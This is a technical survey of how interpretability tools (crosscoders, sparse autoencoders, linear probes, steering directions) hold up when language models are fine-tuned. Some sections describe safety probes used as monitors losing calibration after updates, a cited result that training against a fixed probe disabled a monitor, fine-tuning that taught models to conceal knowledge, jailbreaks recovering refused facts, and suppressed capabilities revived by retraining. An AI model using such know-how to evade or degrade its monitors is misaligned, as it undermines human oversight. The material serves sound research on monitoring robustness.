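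To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. They find the multiplier β that brings βf·d_chat closest to the base model's activations, find another for the chat model's activations, and divide the first by the second. If the multipliers are 0.72 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.8, and the concept is nearly as strong in the base model. To distinguish decoupling from shrinkage, they calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most failed these tests. The worst affected were also the hardest to interpret. This may partly explain why Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond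 to several unrelated things.

Minder and colleagues corrected the problem by replacing the penalty with a limit on the average number of active features. Two copies of a shared concept use twice as much of the limit as one, and the loss no longer pushes weak directions towards zero. Most of the features that this version labelled chat-only passed the tests. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

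### What remains specific to the chat model

Several of the features that passed respond to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for harmful instructions and stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond to questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, or requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

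To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting output probabilities were from the chat model's own. Near the start of each response, adding the more chat-specific half of the corrected crosscoder's 3,176 top-ranked features to those activations closed about 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Using the chat model's own activations at the template tokens worked at least as well as adding the more specific half. Much of what distinguishes the chat model at this layer is therefore concentrated in a few positions in the text.

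The crosscoder's list of features is incomplete. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as the part it reconstructed.

A chat-specific feature isn't necessarily new either. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that became active on different text. This helps reconcile their results with those of Galichin and colleagues, who also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B but traced it to existing features. Researchers who reuse an SAE treat a feature as the same if it has the same direction, while those who use a crosscoder, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, treat it as the same if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes.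 A refusal feature could therefore be old when identified by its direction and specific to the chat model when identified by the inputs that activate it.

### Good reconstruction with less useful features

When an old SAE no longer fits a model, researchers can train the SAE a little further, as Kissane and colleagues did. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also restores the usefulness of individual features. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous version of the model, and trained control models on real text for the same number of steps. By the fifth round, the self-trained models were worse than the controls at predicting real text, with perplexity 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

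The original SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations progressively worse than the controls', except in an early layer of Gemma, where little changed. Training the SAEs further on each new version of the model removed most of this difference. The researchers then trained probes to recognise concepts from the activity of one, two, five or all of the features. In Pythia, probes on a few features remained worse than in the control even after the SAE was trained further, but probes on all the features did about as well, so the information was still there but spread over more features.

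An adapted dictionary can reconstruct activations as well as before even though a probe on a single feature becomes less accurate. Suppose feature a is +1 if a text is in French and −1 if it isn't, while feature b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of a. A probe on a alone always identifies French correctly. The adapted dictionary might instead contain (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are the same two axes rotated by 45 degrees. Reconstruction is unchanged, and a probe on both new features still recovers a perfectly. But the first new feature is zero whenever a and b differ, so a probe on it alone has to guess half the time, and its accuracy falls to 75%.

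Gupte and colleagues prove this for linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity requirement. Real SAEs have less freedom to rotate their features, so the proof shows only that the two tests can disagree. In Gemma, further SAE training repaired much of the clearest loss in sparse probing, while ablating features gave mixed results. The study also trained each model only once, and it used purely synthetic text, which makes the training harsher than normal fine-tuning. It measured damage relative to the controls, so its results don't show how much ordinary further training harms features.

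*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and used fewer features than SAEs trained on base models, but were far worse at detecting AI-generated text. After adapting a dictionary to a new checkpoint, researchers should therefore retest each feature they rely on, for example by checking its label on new text and steering with it again.

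### Old and new versions of one concept

Whether a feature survived may not have a single answer, even with perfect measurements. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has discussed an example in which a model represents elephants with a direction e, and a circuit reads e to recall that elephants are afraid of mice. Developers then fine-tune the model on the Scrabble scores of words. The elephant direction shifts to e′, and new circuits learn to read e′. The fine-tuning data contain nothing about animals' fears, so the old circuit has little pressure to change and keeps reading e.

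For example, let s be a direction for high-scoring words, perpendicular to e, and let e′ = 0.8e + 0.6s. The table gives the strength of the signal each circuit receives.

| Activation after fine-tuning | Old circuit, reads e | New circuit, reads e′ |
|---|---|---|
| "Elephant" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A high-scoring word such as "quiz" | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Elephant", after a researcher removes e | 0 | 0.36 |

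Three researchers could describe the same network differently and all be correct. One who matches directions with a cutoff of 0.7 would conclude that the elephant feature survived, since e and e′ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Another who reuses the old SAE might find the old elephant feature active at 0.8, the Scrabble feature active at 0.6, and no new features. A third who trains a new SAE might find a single direction, e′, that is also partly active on "quiz".

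Bushnaq thinks a good interpretability tool should show both circuits and both directions, without treating them as one feature. Asking which direction each circuit reads is then more useful than asking whether "the elephant feature" is still there. For example, someone who tries to remove the concept from the model by removing e, and then tests only the old circuit, will conclude that the concept is gone even though the new circuit still receives more than a third of its signal.

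## Whether probes and concept directions survive further training

A linear probe keeps reading the same direction however much further training changes the model. A company that monitors a model with a probe would still like to keep using it when the developer releases a new version, because otherwise someone has to find labelled prompts and fit another probe each time.

### One probe on a base model and its successors

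*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a transfer test on four base models. Each has two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. The distillation consisted of fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger R1 model.

Tsatsos trained a probe to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, using XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompts that were not in its training data, then applied the base model's probe unchanged to both successor models.

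The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The last column gives the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones.

| Base model and successor | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor | Rotation |
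|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
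| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and it achieved 92 to 98% of the new probe's improvement over chance. On prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, its AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The largest gain there was in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, but the old probe still reached only 0.755, compared with 0.815 for a new one. An old probe can therefore perform better on a new model than on the original and still miss much of what a new probe would detect.

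These results don't establish that the probes work equally well on the successors. The 95% intervals for the XSTest changes extend as far as −0.045, and they are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts. The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tried some checkpoints trained that way, but their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so the training had barely changed the probe's inputs.

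### Why a rotation need not hurt

A probe computes the score w · x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are the probe's weights and offset. If training moves x at right angles to w, the score stays the same.

Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are d apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

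AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d = 2.5, the AUROC is 0.96.

Suppose the difference between the two average activations is (2.5, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Further training could rotate this difference by 35 degrees in at least two ways. If it becomes (2.5, 1.75), the probe's scores are as far apart as before, and the AUROC is still 0.96. If it keeps its length, it becomes (2.05, 1.43). The separation between the probe's scores then falls to cos 35°, or 82%, of its original value, but the AUROC falls only to 0.93.

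Tsatsos used the formula to convert each AUROC into a separation. On the distilled models, the old probe kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved. This was more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probe doesn't read. Predictions from the angle can also be too high. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the predicted figure for a rotation of 17 degrees was 95%, but the probe kept 88%. With only eight test groups, all these percentages are uncertain by around 10 points or more.

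Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The angle between an old and a new direction is therefore a poor substitute for running the old probe.

### Ranking and calibration

The AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the scores of safe prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If fine-tuning adds 1.3 to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, but the same threshold now flags 15% of safe prompts.

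*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports much the same result in real models. Shire and Kim fitted probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then ran 18 tests on public model updates without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

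The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe was moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, while the AUROC only went from 0.917 to 0.911. Moving a probe between the first two instruction-tuned releases of the same model cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth of its old value, but it also cut the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%. Someone who checked only the AUROC would have missed both failures.

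The four updates involving preference optimisation or later training changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. Most of the large changes came from turning base models into chat models. But Shire and Kim also used different data and prompt formats for the two groups of updates, so the kind of training may not explain the difference.

They could account for most of the changes using the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores on the new model. These gave the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved. In all nine tests of the first group, they brought the false-alarm rate back to its target by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold, which required no new labels.

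Like the intercept adjustments of Lucas's forecasters, this repair corrects the current error but doesn't help predict the next one. After these updates, harmful prompts still usually scored higher than harmless ones, so that claim was close to structural, but the original threshold no longer reliably flagged 1% of harmless prompts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a shift in scores completely disabled a monitor when a model was trained against a fixed probe.

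### What the surviving probes detect

A probe for unsafe requests might survive further training because the model still represents harm in the same way, or because the probe responds to alarming words in the request, which training doesn't change. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier given only the text. On XSTest, where both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier.

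OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts as harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of them. The signal that survived training therefore partly reflects whether a prompt sounds harmful.

We learn little from a probe surviving further training if it relies on the words of the prompt, because any competent language model has to represent those words. Circuits made of general-purpose components have the same problem. Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is therefore as important as comparing a circuit with one from another task.

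Poor transfer can also have a superficial cause, such as a longer prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted a model by training its prompt instead of its weights, and a probe's scores fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73. But transfer also got worse when the original prompt was padded to the same length.

### Probes for knowledge and belief

Some probes can't rely on alarming words in the prompt, because they predict an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ in a country. They gave base models the text "This document describes", followed by the country's name, and trained a probe to predict the number the base model would give when asked. They then applied the probe to the chat model's activations and checked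 its predictions using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

For countries and many facts about occupations, the old probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a new one. Both probes often did badly for politicians and invented names. Instruction tuning had apparently taught the models to withhold some of this information without removing it or changing how they encode it.

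Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the chat models use this information, because predictions from probes trained on the chat models correlated with the models' choices when they compared two countries or occupations. This evidence is weaker because the same correlation would appear if the models chose using a different copy of the information, and because Shrivastava and Holtzman reported the layer with the highest correlation in each case. An ablation or steering experiment would be a better test.

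A probe meant to detect a model's beliefs may become less accurate because the beliefs have changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents that described invented organisations as real, and used the original probes to separate real people, places and things from fictional or made-up ones.

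In Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The probe still scored about 0.98 on simple true and false statements, so it hadn't stopped working in general. The model's answers also changed. It had given a 3% chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real, and now it gave 53%. So at least part of the fall in AUROC probably reflects a real change in the model.

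In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, although the model's answers had also become much less reliable. But the probe had, on average, given real things a probability of being real 29 points higher than it gave made-up things, and this gap shrank to 11 points. As in the threshold tests, the probe's ranking changed less than its scores.

The AUROC also depended on the starting checkpoint. It fell only to 0.75 when Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen's base model on the same documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. After a further round of supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to conceal what they had learned, the AUROC rose to about 0.91, higher than before any of this training.

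### Probes carried between unrelated models

Probes can even work on models that share no training history. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families. They first ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models in a pair and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, because different models use different coordinates. They refitted only this rotation and left the probe unchanged.

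When transferred to another model, probes that averaged over each class kept 94 to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on properties of the input, such as whether a request is unsafe. They did worse at predicting sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to agree with the user. A transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for one trained on the target model. Part of the loss arose because the models gave in to users on different prompts. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem, since labels based on the old model's behavior may be wrong for the new one.

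These results also make a probe's continued success after fine-tuning weaker evidence that the underlying mechanism survived. If one probe can detect unsafe requests from the representations of models with unrelated weights, this may be because the models all learned from similar text. A fine-tuned model could then keep the signal that the probe detects even if fine-tuning had changed much of the mechanism that produces it.

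Comparing probe weights would have been misleading here. On a task about mathematics problems, the transferred and newly trained probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, yet the transferred one kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. (In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of less than 0.02 in size, so 0.13 isn't negligible.)

### Directions that read and directions that steer

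Detecting a concept and steering with it can call for different directions, though researchers often use the same one for both. Suppose, for example, that the activation is (t + n, n), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2.

The difference between the two class averages points along (1, 0). A probe along this direction outputs t + n and has an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe points along (1, −1), which cancels the noise and outputs t exactly. But if the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, a push along (1, −1) has 71% of the effect of an equally large push along (1, 0).

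Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models. They used the family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction avoid noise, and a very large one gives Δμ itself. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

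The best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, but a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

The best probe may also be more fragile than the simple difference. It depends on how the noise appears in both coordinates, so it is less autonomous in Haavelmo's terms. If further training changed the activation in the example to (t + n, −n), the old best probe would output t + 2n, and its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.64. The simple difference, which lies along (1, 0), would stay at 0.76.

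Alpman and Altun found a trade-off of this kind when transferring probes between models. On a truthfulness test, replacing a probe that partly corrected for noise with the simple difference lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 for probes trained on the target model, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 for probes transferred from another model. On XSTest, the simple difference transferred with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. Whether the simple difference also lasts longer across checkpoints of one model still needs testing.

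Steering directions seem to transfer less well than probes. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred both between models, the probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this difference comes from the AUROC scale, because a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation with little change in AUROC. Measured by separation, the probes kept 65 to 79% and still did better than the steering directions in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps used to transfer between models may also have caused some of the loss. Even so, a team that uses one direction for both probing and steering should repeat the steering experiment after further training, even if the probe still works.

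## Why behaviour can change long before representions do

Shrivastava and Holtzman's chat models withheld facts that a probe could still read from their activations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long such a gap can last. They fine-tuned small transformers on an artificial grammar with some of its rules left out. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but kept representing them for orders of magnitude longer.

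### A grammar with known rules

The grammar comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. A program starts with one symbol, replaces it with two lower-level symbols, replaces each of those in turn, and stops when it reaches the tokens. Each symbol has several alternative expansions, called synonyms, and the program picks one at random. Here is a small version with two levels of rules:

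| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | X Y | X X |
| Q | Y X | Y Y |
| X | a b | c a |
| Y | b c | a a |

One possible sequence is "cabc":

```
      P
    /   \
   X     Y
  / \   / \
 c   a b   c
```

A network trained on such sequences receives only the tokens. But each pair of symbols has at most one possible parent, so the tokens determine the whole tree. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn such data by representing synonyms alike. Here, that would mean representing both "ab" and "ca" as X.

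Luo and colleagues used a grammar with four levels of rules, which gives sequences of 16 tokens. Each level had 24 symbols, and each symbol had 6, 8 or 10 synonyms. With 6 synonyms, the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, sequences. After pretraining on the full grammar, they fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of each symbol's rules. Nothing penalised the other half, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

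If fine-tuning keeps only the first rules in the small example, the fine-tuning data contain just "abbc" and "bcab". Suppose someone then prompts the model with "ca", a way of writing X that no longer appears in the data. A model that still represents "ca" as X will continue with "bc", because under the remaining rules only Y follows X. A model that has lost this representation has no basis for choosing between "bc" and "ab".

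### Three measurements

Luo and colleagues tracked three quantities during fine-tuning:

1. **Rules used in generation.** The model writes sequences, and the researchers work out their trees and count how many nodes at each level use a deleted rule.
2. **Similarity of representations.** The researchers replace one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym and compare the model's final-layer activations before and after. The similarity is q = (1/d) × the average of h · h′, where h and h′ are the two standardised activations and d is their number of entries. A value near 1 means that the model represents the synonyms alike.
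3. **Prediction loss.** The model predicts the last token of sequences that use only kept rules, only deleted rules, or deleted rules in the context and kept rules for the continuation.

The share of nodes with deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. Meanwhile, q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. The loss on sequences made entirely of deleted rules rose early, but when deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss stayed close to the best possible value until q fell. The model could therefore still interpret deleted rules in the context after it had stopped producing them.

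Prompts containing deleted rules didn't bring those rules back either. When Luo and colleagues gave the model half a sequence to complete, nearly every node it added used a kept rule.

### Why suppression is fast

The time until the model stopped using deleted rules at level ℓ grew roughly as

t ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2),

where m_keep is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, suppression at the fourth level should take 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as long as at the first.

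Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the initial training signal, which depends on how much the correct next-token probabilities have changed. At the lowest level, a token that had six possible successors with probability 1/6 each now has three with probability 1/3. At higher levels, the next token depends on a longer chain of random choices. These even out the probabilities, so deleting rules changes them less. The typical change is

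Δp ≈ √[(1/v) × (1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)],

where v is the number of symbols per level and m is the original number of rules per symbol. With v = 24, m = 6 and m_keep = 3, the change is 0.083 at the first level and 0.022 at the fourth. That makes the signal 3.8 times weaker, not 5.2, because the simpler formula assumes that fine-tuning keeps only a small fraction of the rules.

The argument is strictly valid only for the lowest level. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network, in which features cannot adapt. This approximation began to suppress the lowest-level rules on time, but took longer than the real network at higher levels. They consider the formula's success at those levels an open problem.

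### Why representations fail later

Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss of representations to accumulated noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the weights keep moving slightly even after the model's outputs have adapted.

The learning rate, η, affects the two processes differently. The optimiser they used, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves a distance ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it typically moves only η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

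t = D/η for a steady signal, and t = (D/η)² for noise.

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to suppress a behaviour and quadruples the number needed to lose the representations. If suppression takes 100 steps and the loss of representations takes 100,000, these become 200 and 400,000. By the time the behaviour has changed by the same amount, noise has moved the weights only 1/√2, or 71%, as far as it would have at the original rate.

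The experiments matched both predictions. Across three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, the suppression curves coincided when Luo and colleagues multiplied time by η, and the representation curves coincided when they multiplied it by η².

They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations still deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

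Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero at every step, made the damage come sooner. It acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. The effect was large only when this was fewer steps than the noise needed to cause the damage. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead delayed the damage, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither method changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, because the weights had to move only slightly for that to happen.

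### Reviving a suppressed capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning can hide a capability without removing it. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count letters, mostly the letter a, and fine-tuned it to count b. The fine-tuning strings always had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

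The fine-tuned model did badly at its old task of counting a's. But when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its performance, and a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" over the old capability. Retraining revived the capability in about 3,000 steps, whereas a model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. When pretraining had included many examples of counting b's, revival took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

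Something similar happened in models that write children's stories. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the model that had never seen them. But nearly all the reported shares are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the samples were very small.

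Luo and colleagues' results suggest that revival becomes harder as fine-tuning continues. Soon after suppression, their model relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. After the representations had deteriorated, only the top level kept this advantage. But relearning had already begun to slow while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, because fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable. Slow revival is therefore not proof that a representation has gone. (This experiment used only one training run.)

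### Evidence from natural language

Luo and colleagues repeated their measurements on a 34-million-parameter model trained on passages that switched randomly between English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. Its representations of French, measured by whether it still distinguished normal sentences from ones with shuffled words, deteriorated only after about step 100. Until then, a relevant French context helped the model predict an English sentence as much as a relevant English context did.

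Retraining on both languages from step 100 restored the model's French almost immediately. When retraining started from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had learned only English. The same pattern appeared with English and Turkish.

The slower process was still fast, since 100 steps at 32,768 tokens per step is 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the model's pretraining. Weight decay can't explain the pattern, because it would take about 170,000 steps to act at the settings used, and the pattern also appeared without it.

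Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a related pattern in a larger model, OLMo 2 1B, when they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. To test whether the old facts were still there during the collapse, they removed the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This largely eliminated the collapse, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

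They explain the collapse with a simpler network in which early training moves the activations for all old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The differences between those activations hardly change, so the facts remain distinguishable. When the new facts concerned real products, whose names gave clues to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but removing the component still restored most of it.

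The learning rate also matters in larger models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained Yi-6B to forget selected texts in 100 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.000005, its accuracy on these texts fell from 79% to 9%, but brief retraining on them brought it back to 80%. At a rate six times higher, accuracy fell to 0%, and the same retraining raised it only to 2%. Behaviour before retraining barely showed this difference, although the activations had moved more than ten times as far at the higher rate. But this training deliberately raised the loss on the selected texts, so the permanent damage may not have come from accumulated noise.

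### What this means for explanations

An explanation can correctly describe what a model represents but wrongly predict what the model will do. In the small grammar, the model could still represent 'ca' as X long after it had stopped writing 'ca' often. Refusal training may have a similar effect if it changes a model's answers but leaves its knowledge of harmful subjects in place.

Luo and colleagues compared activations within each checkpoint and fitted new probes as training went on, so their results don't show whether a probe fitted before fine-tuning would have kept working. If all the activations shifted together, as in Palit and colleagues' account, such a probe could need a new threshold, as in Shire and Kim's tests.

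Claims about particular neurons may be even more fragile. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked which neurons responded most to pieces of Python grammar during the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. The model's loss on the grammar had mostly settled by 84 billion tokens, but only 14% of the neurons identified then were still among the most responsive to the same piece of grammar at 2 trillion tokens. Removing the earlier sets of neurons from the 2-trillion-token model did not clearly do more damage than removing random neurons. Yet probes could read the grammar with over 99% accuracy at each checkpoint where they were tried.

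An explanation that holds after a little fine-tuning may not hold after much more. Suppose an explanation still holds after 1,000 steps but would eventually fail because of noise. Another 9,000 steps at the same learning rate would leave the weights √10, or about 3.2, times as far from their starting point. At twice the learning rate, they would be about 6 times as far away. The model's behaviour may look the same throughout, so researchers should report the learning rate and number of steps for which they tested an explanation.

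### How far the synthetic results extend

The Random Hierarchy Model is much simpler than natural language. Every sequence has a tree of the same shape, every expansion has only one possible parent, and a symbol's rules are all equally likely (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*). A network therefore never has to work out which words belong together. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) calls this a central limitation of such studies.

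Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning also removed rules without adding any. They argue that its average gradient neither protected nor damaged the representations of deleted rules, so noise was the main cause of damage. Training on a new task could directly change old representations and damage them sooner. Noise may also do less damage in large models. In the one layer that Wilam measured, over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, the weights moved only 30% as far as independent random steps would have taken them.

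The evidence that behaviour can change before representations now includes models with billions of parameters, but the evidence for the exact scaling laws comes from the synthetic grammar. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single code format, and saw the two timescales only "in limited cases". A more direct test would be to fine-tune copies of a large model at two learning rates, one twice the other. If noise causes the loss of representations, that loss should take about four times as long at the lower rate.

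## How the training objective changes the mechanism

Luo and colleagues found that how long a representation lasts depends on the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning. It should also depend on the training objective, by analogy with Lucas's argument. An ideal test would be to train copies of one base model with different objectives until they behave alike, then compare the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Several recent studies of mathematical reasoning and of refusing harmful requests come close to this design.

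### One dictionary for a whole training run

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The main runs used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and enclosed in required markers, such as a pair of answer tags.

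Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, pools activations from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, and trains one SAE on all of them. They then froze the SAE and applied it to each checkpoint, so every feature kept the same direction throughout. The drift of a feature is

drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the first.

Like a crosscoder, this dictionary was fitted to the later checkpoints, so it can describe what changed but doesn't test whether an explanation from before training would have held.

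Most of the drift occurred in about ten features. Drift was also concentrated near the output. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, compared with 0.060 in layer 27 of the 28-layer model. The features that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, formula edges, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that became less active respond to the things and units mentioned in the problem, and to connecting text. About 86% of the total increase happened in the first 50 steps.

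One would expect this reward to cause drift in the late layers, because they prepare the choice of the next token and the model had to learn to write particular tokens around its answer. The SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so it could have missed a new mechanism. The absolute size of the drift is hard to judge, since Du and colleagues give a maximum of 0.060 when they compare layers but elsewhere report a drift of 0.47 for a single feature.

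### What steering reproduces

To test whether these features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model's activations in layer 27. They scored the answers in several ways. Strict accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and in the wrapper, as the reward required. Lenient accuracy is the share that are correct, with or without the wrapper, and the wrapper rate is the share that use the wrapper, whether or not they are correct.

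| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before training, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

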